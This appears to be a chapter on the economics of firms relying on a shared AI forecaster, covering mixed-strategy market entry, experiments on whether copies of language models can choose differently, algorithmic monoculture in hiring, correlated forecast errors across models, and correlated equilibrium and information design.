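The ten identical firms could avoid all making the same choice if each randomised, entering with probability p. A firm that enters can expect 9p of the other nine to enter too, so its expected profit is 5.5 − (1 + 9p), or 4.5 − 9p million. At p = 1/2 this is zero, which is also what a firm earns by staying out, so no firm can gain by changing its odds. Every firm would want to enter for certain if p were lower and to stay out if it were higher. The only stable rule that all ten firms can share is therefore to enter with probability 1/2, which game theorists call a mixed-strategy equilibrium.

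The firms must make their random draws separately. If all ten relied on the same coin flip, as with the oracle's randomised forecast, each would still enter half the time, but they would all enter together.

| | Each firm tosses its own coin | One coin decides for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of entrants | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 5 |
| Chance that more than five enter | 38% | 50% |
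| Chance that all ten enter | 0.1% | 50% |
| Average profit per firm (million) | 0 | −2.25 |

A single firm couldn't tell the two arrangements apart by looking at its own decisions, since it enters half the time in both.

Flipping separate coins prevents the worst losses, but on average the firms earn nothing in a market where three entrants could have earned 7.5 million between them. They would do better if they agreed that each of the ten would enter with probability 1/4, which would earn them about 5.6 million in total on average. But a firm that broke the agreement and entered for certain would expect to earn 2.25 million, four times what it would earn by keeping to it.

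### How correlation widens the swings

Between separate coins and a single shared coin lie many degrees of similarity. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for the effect on total demand. If N agents each enter with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the variance of the number who enter is

N p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Each agent's own choice adds p(1 − p) to the variance, and these terms make up the whole variance when ρ is zero. Each agent's pairing with each of the N − 1 others adds a further ρp(1 − p). For the ten firms, the variance is 2.5 with separate coins (ρ = 0) and 25 with a shared coin (ρ = 1), which gives the standard deviations of 1.6 and 5 in the table.

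If 100 people each go to the bar with probability 0.6 and choose independently, attendance has a variance of 24 and a standard deviation of about 5, so it usually falls between 50 and 70. If the correlation ρ between any two people's choices is 0.7, the variance is 24 × 70.3, or about 1,687, and the standard deviation is 41. That correlation could arise if each person followed a shared signal 84 percent of the time and chose independently otherwise. About 93 people would come on a "go" signal and about 10 on a "stay home" signal. Attendance would still average 60, but it would almost never be near 60 on a given night.

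Even a weak correlation matters in a large group. If ρ is 0.05, the standard deviation for 100 people rises from 5 to 12. Adding people doesn't average out the swings when their choices are correlated. Among 10,000 people, the standard deviation is about 0.5 percent of the population if they choose independently, but still 41 percent if ρ = 0.7.

### Whether language models can choose differently

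*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether copies of a language model can avoid each other's choices. Its experiment put 12 open-ended requests, such as naming a city or a colour, to 16 language models and 301 people. In the picking treatment, any valid answer would do. In the coordination treatment, participants gained by giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and in the divergence treatment by giving a different one. Each model answered every request 50 times per treatment, in separate conversations. The agreement rate is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match.

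| Treatment | Two people | Two copies of the same model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Coordination | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Divergence | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

When there was an incentive to differ, copies of the same model matched less than half as often as in the picking treatment, but they were still nearly eight times as likely to match as two people were. Pairing different models removed most of the gap between copies and people. Pairs that gave similar answers in the picking treatment also tended to match more often in the divergence treatment.

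The averages combine very different results from individual models. Gemma 3 27B matched its copies 93 percent of the time in the divergence treatment, about as often as when it had no reason to differ, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 11 and 12 percent of the time. Models that reason before answering did better as a group, but every model did worse than the people.

The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them understood the task. In the divergence treatment, their reasoning focused on picking obscure cities instead of obvious ones. This strategy works when the opponent reasons differently, but a copy of the same model can reason the same way and pick the same obscure city.

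Ballestero and colleagues tried several remedies. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's text is. The lowest setting increased agreement in all three treatments. The highest reduced it, but not by a statistically significant amount, and people still diverged more successfully. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average, though it helped models that don't reason before answering. Giving the models personas based on the human participants made them behave more like people, but they still did much worse than people in the divergence treatment.

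Asking each model to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random worked better. Copies of the same model then agreed 12 percent of the time, and different models agreed 4 percent of the time. Some agreement is unavoidable, since even random choices of a month match one time in twelve. The models could therefore have used a better method than the one they used when simply told to be different.

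A player asked to name a city has thousands of options, but a firm deciding whether to enter a market has only two. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 models in games with two to ten options, telling each one that the other player was running the same model. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for an equilibrium benchmark. The smaller, openly available models had their lowest scores in games that rewarded different choices, with several below −0.5. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games.

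Randomising alone can't explain such a high score, because two copies using the same odds in a two-option game will choose differently at most half the time. Something must have distinguished the copies, most likely the experiment's labels, "Player 1" and "Player 2". Rival firms have no agreed numbering unless somebody supplies one. Sinishaw and colleagues also found that coordination became much less reliable with four or more agents, though they didn't test the two strongest models in those games because of the cost.

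### Repeated competition for limited capacity

Mori and Johnson tested whether AI agents learn to share a scarce resource. In 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, three or four agents each chose whether to request a unit of something like electricity, when there was enough for only one or two of them. The agents couldn't communicate, but they knew the capacity and saw recent demand. An agent gained a point if it made a request and the system had room, or if it made no request and the system was overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point.

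With four agents and two units, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds, and the smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8 percent. If each agent had made requests at random half the time, so that average demand matched capacity, they would have overloaded it in 31.25 percent. The equivalent baseline for three agents and one unit is 25.9 percent. Mori and Johnson also gave all three agents in that setting the same personality. Risk-averse agents overloaded the system in 25 percent of rounds, trend-followers in 81 percent and optimists in 89 percent. Agents told to do the opposite of the majority still overloaded it in 70 percent.

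The random baselines make the agents look worse than they were, because the scoring rewarded correct guesses and put no special penalty on overload. With four agents and two units, an agent that requests a unit wins if at most one of the other three does the same, while an agent that holds back wins only if all three others request one. The two choices are equally good when each agent requests a unit about 65 percent of the time, and the system then overloads in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models came close to that equilibrium, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

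Correlation can't fully explain the overloads, which Mori and Johnson attribute to similar reasoning that makes the agents move together. If average demand had equalled the capacity of two units, overloads could have occurred in at most two thirds of rounds, however correlated the agents were, because each overload requires at least three requests. The larger models must therefore have made too many requests overall. In the three-agent runs with a shared personality, a measure of how independently the agents varied was between 2.88 and 2.98 out of 3, compared with 2.80 for agents tossing coins, though the measure counts an agent that never changes its choice as independent, which raises the score. These agents seem to have shared a tendency to request the resource too often, more than a tendency to request it at the same time. The variance formula doesn't capture that kind of similarity,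 because it measures swings around the average and not whether the average is too high.

The finding that larger models do worse is only weak evidence that size is the cause. The groups were tiny, and the runs with larger and smaller models also differed in the personalities they used and in how they added randomness. Mori and Johnson report no confidence intervals for the comparison. The models span several generations, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all of them are now old.

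An earlier experiment produced much milder crowding. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. Agents could talk to others nearby and remember what had happened. In all ten runs, the number in the bar settled slightly above the threshold. The share of agents inside who stayed put at each step fell from 76.5 to 42.4 percent when the bar was crowded. One agent repeatedly left to make room for others.

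All 20 agents shared a model but ended up with different positions, memories and conversations. They also moved one square at a time and could turn back, so they could correct a mistake before everyone had made it, which a firm that has already built a factory can't do. Takata and colleagues also gave the agents no goal, and many seemed to want company as much as comfort, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well competitors would share a market.

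Observing rivals doesn't necessarily help either. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, play a version of the El Farol game for 20 rounds. The more the agents saw of each other's past choices, the worse the group tended to do, because the agents reacted to the same history and attendance swung between overcrowding and underuse. Firms that move simultaneously also see only what their rivals did last time. If they entered one after another, they could see how many places remained.

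A lasting division of the market also requires some competitors to keep doing what they did before. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, found that people in a group task changed their answers less as the rounds went on. In groups of language models, nearly every agent often switched at first, and the agents generally kept switching much more than the people did. Further training reduced the models' switching.

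### Reasoning models with a random number generator

Newer models can reason about equilibria and use software tools, so they might be able to solve the problem with a random number generator. Foster (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Mix?* by having six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, play matching pennies, a two-player game in which one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player can be beaten, so both need to randomise.

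Without a generator, reasoning made the models more predictable. When Foster raised the matching player's prize for one option, the equilibrium still required that player to choose each option half the time. All six models chose the option with the large prize at least 95 percent of the time, much as people had in an earlier experiment. In many replies, the models worked out the equilibrium odds correctly and then settled on a single action. One model wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium and continued, "But since I have to pick one".

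When the prizes favoured neither option, the three commercial models chose whichever was listed first in at least 348 of 360 replies. Foster varied the order, so each option was still chosen about half the time overall. But if ten firms had asked the same question with the options in the same order, nearly all of them would have received the same answer.

Foster also gave the models explicit odds to follow. Without a generator, they nearly always chose the likelier option when the odds were unequal. When the odds were even and the models could see their previous choices, five of the six switched in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. Two copies that alternate like this and begin with the same choice will keep matching. When given a generator, all six models used it in almost every decision. Their average error, which had been between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points, fell to 3 points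 or less, about what chance alone would produce.

The improvement was less consistent when the models had to choose their own odds in the game. Haiku used the generator almost every time and Luna usually did, and Foster found no statistically clear way for an opponent to exploit either model. Gemini used it in only 38 percent of decisions when the prize was largest. Gemma 4, an openly available model, used it in 7 percent of decisions with raised prizes. An opponent who had learned the other four models' habits could earn about 4 to 14 percent more than in equilibrium.

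Foster's game has two players with opposed interests, so it tests the ability to randomise but doesn't show how ten rivals would share a market. The three commercial models are also lighter versions, and stronger ones might use the generator more reliably. For now, Foster suggests giving a model both the generator and the odds when the right odds are known.

In an entry market, the right probability of entering depends on how many rivals are deciding. It is one half with ten firms and about 24 percent with twenty. If all twenty firms still entered with probability one half, each entrant would expect to lose 5 million, even if their draws were independent.

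## When rivals share the model's mistakes

In the ten-firm market, the oracle's demand forecast was correct, and the firms lost money because too many of them entered. When employers each have one job to fill, the number of hires is fixed, so excess entry can't occur, but employers who consult the same oracle still share its mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an oracle can leave employers worse off than if each had relied on its own, less accurate judgment.

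### Two employers and one ranking

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A candidate would be worth the same to either firm, but neither firm knows how much. Each firm can use a ranking from its own recruiters or from an algorithm. The two teams of recruiters are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate than either team, but it gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept the first offer they get.

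To work through a case, we need a rule for how rankings go wrong. One that Kleinberg and Raghavan use is the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a number φ, so a higher φ means a more accurate ranking. Suppose that there are three candidates. One, the star, is worth 10 million to an employer, and the other two are worth so little that we can ignore them. If φ is 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm, the recruiters put the star first 57.1 percent of the time and the algorithm 60.2 percent. A firm can then expect to earn the following, in millions:

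| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 4.42 | 4.31 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 4.63 | 4.38 |

A firm earns more with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and earn 4.38 million each. They would have earned 4.42 million each if neither had adopted it. With the shared ranking, both firms miss the star 12.4 percent of the time, because a single mistake, ranking the star last, makes them both miss. With separate rankings, both miss the star only 11.6 percent of the time, because the second firm's recruiters may still notice the star after the first firm has overlooked them.

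An independent ranking gives the firm that hires second a better chance of getting the star than its rival's ranking does, even when the two are equally accurate. If φ were 2 for both, that chance would be 31.3 percent with an independent ranking and 28.6 percent with the rival's.

The general proof starts with an algorithm that is no better than the recruiters and gradually improves it. At some point, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm becomes indifferent between the algorithm's ranking and its own recruiters' ranking. If both firms use the algorithm at that point, each earns what it would earn by using its own recruiters against a rival with the algorithm. But a firm using its own recruiters earns more if its rival also relies on the less accurate recruiters, because the rival is then more likely to leave the best candidate behind. Both firms would therefore earn more if neither used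 the algorithm. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers to use it, and both are still worse off than if neither did.

The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either must be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm must do better when its rival is less accurate. The Mallows model of error always meets both conditions, but some other models don't. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard alternative, sharing a ranking makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

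Even where the trap exists, it can be limited to a narrow range of accuracy. In the example with the star, it operates only if the algorithm puts the star first between 59.2 and 61.7 percent of the time. With a less accurate algorithm, one of the firms would keep its recruiters, and with a more accurate one, both firms would gain from sharing it. The losses are also small, about 1 percent for the two firms in this example and about 4 percent in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases. In another of their cases, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected value falls only from 0.552 to 0.551.

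A firm loses when its rival adopts the same algorithm, even if the algorithm is perfect. In the example, a firm would expect to earn 7.14 million as the only user of a perfect algorithm, but 5 million once its rival had it too. The rival would gain what the firm lost, and one of them would always hire the star. Their combined earnings can fall only if the algorithm makes mistakes that they can share.

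### Markets with many employers

The loss to employers can be much larger when there are many of them. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which each firm has several jobs and applicants also have preferences among the firms. When firms evaluate applicants independently, an applicant gets a job if at least one firm scores them above the hiring cutoff, so the outcome depends on their highest score. With enough firms, that score separates strong applicants from weaker ones almost perfectly, even if each firm's evaluations are poor. When all the firms share one evaluation, each applicant has only one score, and adding firms doesn't make it more accurate.

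This result holds only if very large errors are rare, as they are under a bell curve. If they are common enough, an applicant's highest score mostly reflects luck, and independent firms hire almost at random.

Applicants, on the other hand, gain on average from a shared algorithm. The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people find work either way. With a shared algorithm, an applicant who scores well with one firm scores well with all and can choose among them, so everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm. With independent evaluations, many have to settle for a firm lower on their list. But a strong applicant who would almost certainly get a job under independent evaluations may get none if the shared algorithm underrates them.

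### Limits on the loss

Raghavan has since become a critic of the thesis. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its opponents suppose. They point out that both hiring models compare a shared algorithm with evaluators who make independent errors, whereas real recruiters share biases (many overrate attractive candidates, for instance) and real algorithms are trained on overlapping data. The more mistakes the alternatives have in common, the less firms gain from using different ones.

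Their next objection is that firms can usually choose whether to use the shared ranking. Peng and Garg's large losses arise when every firm has to use it, but some firms will switch to an independent evaluation if that would serve them better. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that, with any number of firms and any mix of shared and private sources of advice, the firms' hires in every Nash equilibrium are worth at least half as much as under the best possible choice of sources.

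To see why, compare an equilibrium with the best arrangement. In the equilibrium, earlier firms would already have hired some of the people chosen in the best arrangement. If those people account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the equilibrium is worth at least half as much, since it includes them. Otherwise, the people still available when their firm's turn came account for more than half. Each firm could then switch to the source it uses in the best arrangement and expect to get at least the value of its candidates who are still available. No firm gains by switching in equilibrium, so together the firms must already be earning at least half of the best arrangement's value.

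Half is the worst case, and some markets come close to it. In the example with the star, the firms would earn the most, 8.94 million in total, if one used the algorithm and the other its recruiters. In equilibrium, they earn 98 percent of that. The guarantee requires every source to be right more often than wrong about which of two candidates is better, and without that condition the loss has no limit. It also assumes that no hire has negative value, so it doesn't cover markets like the ten firms', where entrants can lose money.

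Hedden and Raghavan's last objection is that a shared algorithm could combine all the information that separate evaluators hold. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates in which firms used a single shared estimate of each candidate, their own separate estimates, or a shared average of all the separate estimates. The shared average, which brings every estimate into each decision, led to the best hires. Separate estimates came close behind, and the single shared estimate did worst.

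Hedden and Raghavan doubt that rivals could easily build such a combined algorithm, and averaging doesn't always improve accuracy. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a forecasting tournament on new ventures in which the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.74 with how the ventures did. Combining the top three models, or all 20, gave a worse ranking because the weaker models diluted the best one. In the entry market, a better average would not reduce the crowding.

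Firms can also avoid some of the loss by accounting for the fact that their rivals have seen the same ranking. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that total welfare can improve drastically when firms do this instead of just pursuing the algorithm's top candidates.

### Correlated forecasts and correlated errors

How much firms gain from using different sources depends on whether those sources make different mistakes. Error correlation measures this by comparing how far each forecast was from the outcome. If a forecaster gives an event a 70 percent chance, the error is −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't. Two forecasters have a high error correlation if their forecasts tend to be too high on the same questions and too low on the same questions. The similarity of their forecasts is a poor guide to shared mistakes, because two perfect forecasters would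 agree on every question and their agreement wouldn't hurt any client.

The effective number of forecasters turns this into a more intuitive figure. Suppose that N forecasters are equally accurate and that any two of them have an error correlation of ρ. If each one's error has variance σ², the variance of their average error is σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. The average of M independent forecasters would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives

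M = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The bracketed term is the same one that widened the swings in attendance at the bar. Three forecasters with an error correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 3/2.54, or about 1.2, independent forecasters.

| Error correlation | Three forecasters count as | Ten count as | Any number count as at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
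| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The formula leaves out one harmful kind of similarity. If every forecaster is too optimistic by the same amount on every question, that shared bias doesn't affect the correlation, and averaging doesn't remove it.

Error correlation also includes luck. Suppose two people forecast a series of fair coin tosses, each saying 35 or 65 percent at random. Their misjudgments are independent, but their errors have a correlation of 0.92, because both forecasts are too low whenever a coin lands heads and too high whenever it lands tails. The same problem arises with wars and elections, because even ideal forecasts of uncertain events will often miss together. A high error correlation therefore shows that rivals who use the two sources will be surprised at the same time, but not that a better source would have prevented the surprise.

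### Whether another provider makes different mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues made the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In one dataset, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they picked wrong answers at random. In another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

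Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but in the first dataset the difference was only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, and the more accurate two models were, the more their remaining mistakes coincided, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. A firm that switches from one leading model to another may therefore gain less independence than it would by switching to a weaker one.

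Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent would have got none. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because some applicants are unsuited to a job and accurate evaluators should agree about them.

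*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured error correlation on forecasts rather than multiple-choice tests, using 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.75 and 0.74 for the two pairs that included Gemini. The average was 0.77, so by the formula the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which the formula doesn't account for. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but excluding the questions where this seemed likely raised the average correlation slightly, to 0.78.

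Luck probably explains some, but not all, of the 0.77 correlation. The models' average squared errors were between 0.16 and 0.18, while the Metaculus crowd's was 0.084. If the crowd's error was all bad luck, and that luck was all the models shared, the models' errors would have a correlation of only about 0.5. This check is rough because the crowd and the models had different information, but it suggests that the models also shared misjudgments or gaps in their knowledge.

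Spiro's models are now old. The closest measurement on newer ones is in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, for which Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket to four Claude models, the latest being version 4.6, and two Qwen models from 2024. The average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.42 for events before 2025 and 0.62 for events after June 2025, most of which came too late for the models to have learned the outcome in training. The correlation rose mainly among the Claude models, and pairs of one Claude and one Qwen model ranged from 0.32 to 0.53. These figures can't be compared directly with Spiro's, because squared errors measure how far a forecast missed but not in which direction. They also cover only two companies' models.

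*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from competing companies' models on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model specially trained for forecasting differed more from the rest. The first three could have agreed simply because they were all correct, but Aitchison and colleagues also searched for the most accurate team of five forecasts and then tried replacing each member. Replacing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, so each added almost nothing that the other models couldn't supply. All the models worked from research prepared in advance, which may have made their forecasts more alike than if each model had done its own research.

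On this evidence, switching provider restores some independence, and how much depends on the pair of providers. Switching had the same effect in the experiments that rewarded models for giving different answers.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause of these shared errors in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. Late in a model's training, developers usually show it pairs of answers and adjust it to favour the better one. The researchers tested the open model Tulu 3, in two sizes, before and after this step. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. Ten copies of the smaller model were therefore worth about 1.7 independent forecasters before the step and 1.2 after it.

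Among four small models from different developers, errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten forecasters would count as 1.4 independent forecasters at a correlation of 0.68, and as 2.2 at 0.40. In a simulated prediction market, ten copies of one model were right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single copy on its own (70.2 percent).

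The before-and-after test is good evidence that preference training makes copies of a model get the same questions wrong. This may be partly because the model answers more consistently from one run to the next. The test doesn't show that preference training makes different companies' models alike. The questions also came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so models that learned the same myths would get the same questions wrong.

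A single provider may be able to supply models that make different mistakes, depending on what causes the mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. If a mistake comes from random choices made during training, retraining with new random choices can help, and with suitably stable methods the chance that every model fails shrinks exponentially as models are added. But if the data contain no examples of some type of case, all the models may fail on it, and only more data will help. A forecast for a kind of product that nobody has sold before could easily have this problem.

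### How similar is too similar

Jo, Garg and Raghavan, who helped develop the field, raise some of the strongest doubts about these measurements. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), they reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues used. Two models may give the same wrong answer because they share a flaw, or because the question is hard and has a tempting wrong answer. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for each question's difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected.

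They then showed that this correction can hide real similarity, because the only evidence of a question's difficulty is how many models get it wrong. If an analysis includes only OpenAI's models, any mistake they all share makes the question look hard, so the models appear independent. When Jo and colleagues added models from other companies, the similarity among OpenAI's models became visible again. They could not tell whether the full set of models was diverse or was also too uniform to reveal the similarity among its members. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

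Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), tested 50 models against two opposite claims: that algorithms have become so alike that they amount to a single decision-maker, and that equally accurate models give people arbitrarily different results. Their results fell in between, because the models were similar but rewording the prompt produced some variety. Two firms that ask the same model in different words may therefore get different answers, though the difference needn't reflect any extra knowledge.

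For rivals deciding whether to rely on the same oracle, the cause of a shared mistake matters less than whether they have an alternative. If every AI model tends to get a question wrong, a firm gains by keeping its own analysts only if they wouldn't make the same mistake. Applying Kleinberg and Raghavan's model therefore requires comparing the oracle with the sources a firm would otherwise use, and a correlation between AI models doesn't make that comparison.

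### Whether the mistakes reach human forecasters

Shared errors harm rivals only if people act on them. Spiro looked for signs of this among forecasters on Metaculus, using 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the three models predicted, with a correlation of 0.20, but they also moved towards the truth, as forecasts usually do when news arrives. After Spiro allowed for that, the models' remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero.

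The test had only 23 percent power, so about three times in four it would miss an influence of the size Spiro estimated. Spiro calculates that detecting such an influence reliably would take about 500 questions. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to defer to them, unlike a firm with no forecasters of its own.

Spiro also compared people's and models' biases across five subject areas. The two patterns were already similar before ChatGPT's launch, with a correlation of 0.87. This suggests that the models may have learned some of their biases from people, although five areas provide only weak evidence. If they did, a firm that replaces its analysts with an oracle may lose less independence than the correlations between models imply, because its analysts already shared some of the oracle's errors.

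Timing is another weakness of the Metaculus test. Its "after" forecasts were the first ones recorded from February 2023 onward, about two months after ChatGPT's launch. The three models Spiro used to predict the direction of the shift came out later, so the test could detect an influence only if the ChatGPT of early 2023 leaned the same way as they do.

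## Giving rivals different advice

An oracle that knows all ten firms are its clients could pick five at random, privately advise those five to enter, and advise the others to stay out. Each entrant would then earn 0.5 million, which no single published forecast could achieve with identical firms.

### Advice that each firm gains by following

The lottery works because no firm can gain by ignoring its advice. A firm advised to enter knows that four rivals have the same advice, so it will earn 0.5 million by entering and nothing by staying out. A firm advised to stay out knows that five rivals are entering, so it would lose 0.5 million if it entered too. Before the draw, each firm can expect to earn 0.25 million, compared with nothing when each firm tosses its own coin.

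The economist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, describes a chance device that selects a combination of actions and suggests to each player only that player's own part. The suggestions form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from them when the others follow theirs. Let q(a, b) be the probability that the oracle advises a firm to take action a and its rivals to take the combination b, and let u(a, b) be the firm's profit. The obedience condition is that, for every action a the oracle might recommend and every alternative a′,

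Σ q(a, b) [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all combinations b. The weights q(a, b) matter because a firm's own advice is a clue to what its rivals have been advised.

Any lottery among Nash equilibria meets this condition. In the ten-firm market, every set of exactly five entrants is a Nash equilibrium, and the oracle draws one of the 252 possible sets. The firms need different advice, but here it doesn't have to be secret, since no firm would change its mind after seeing the full list of entrants.

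The firms would jointly earn the most, 7.5 million, if only three entered. But a firm advised to stay out would then earn 1.5 million by entering as the fourth. Seven firms have that incentive, and if they all enter, each of the ten loses 4.5 million. Advising four firms to enter fails too, since a fifth would earn 0.5 million by entering.

The oracle can recover some of the lost profit by keeping the number of entrants secret. Suppose it picks four entrants with probability 5/11 and five with probability 6/11. A firm advised to stay out would gain 0.5 million by entering if there are four entrants and lose 0.5 million if there are five. Given that advice, the two cases are equally likely, so the firm can expect no gain from disobeying. No other lottery that the firms would willingly follow earns the ten of them more in total.

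| Arrangement | Average number of entrants | Average total profit (million) | Can a firm gain by deviating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm tosses its own coin | 5 | 0 | No |
| Oracle picks five | 5 | 2.5 | No |
| Oracle secretly picks four or five | 4.5 | 4.1 | No |
| Oracle picks three | 3 | 7.5 | Yes |

### Information design

Economists call the general problem information design. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) survey work on a designer who can't dictate the parties' actions or change their payoffs, but can commit in advance to a rule for what each party will learn. The designer may also know things the parties don't, such as the level of demand. Bergemann and Morris explain that it is enough to study recommendations the parties would obey, because every message leads its reader to some action, and the designer could recommend that action directly instead.

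Whether to inform people publicly or privately depends on how their actions interact. In Bergemann and Morris's main example, a government wants two firms to invest, even when conditions are bad. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and the firms can't tell which they face. A lone investor gains 0.55 in good conditions and loses 1 in bad ones. Suppose each investor gets 0.05 less if both invest, which makes their investments strategic substitutes. The government's best rule is to privately advise both firms to invest when conditions are good, and one firm, chosen at random, when they are bad. Each firm then invests in half of the bad cases. With public announcements, each would invest in at most about 48 percent of them. If each firm instead gained more when both invested, a public signal would work better.

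This example also shows that clients may obey advice that doesn't serve them, because the obedience condition guarantees only that a client can't do better with the information it has. A firm told to invest expects to gain nothing, because the government gives that advice in bad conditions as often as it can without the firm ignoring it. If the firms knew the conditions, they would invest only in good ones and gain 0.25 each on average.

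### Whether people follow private advice

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested the theory on 192 people playing a version of chicken. In this two-player game, the aggressive choice pays best if the other player yields and worst if neither does. Each session had 20 rounds with private advice and 20 without. The players knew the odds behind the advice, and the researchers told them they could ignore it.

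| Type of advice | Is it obedient? | Average payoff if everyone obeys | Advice followed | Advice followed in last five rounds | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery between two Nash equilibria | Yes | 6.00 | 67% | 70% | 5.65 |
| Better than that lottery | Yes | 6.33 | 73% | 76% | 5.44 |
| Worse than any symmetric Nash lottery | Yes | 4.80 | 54% | 53% | 5.18 |
| Best if everyone obeys, but tempting to ignore | No | 6.80 | 60% | 51% | 5.35 |

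Advice to pick five entrants corresponds to the first row, the secret choice of four or five to the second, and the three-entrant plan to the last. People mostly followed advice that was both obedient and profitable. They followed the tempting kind less with experience, as the theory predicts. But the advice did little for their earnings, which averaged 5.39 without it, and the differences in payoff among the four kinds were not statistically significant. Players ignored at least a quarter of even the best advice, and each refusal also affects the other player.

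People seem to resist recommendations partly because they doubt that others will follow theirs. In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) found that people resisted some recommendations in a similar game but followed them when playing against robots that always obeyed. People still followed the recommendations when another person received the robot's earnings, so resentment of the other player's gains was probably not the problem.

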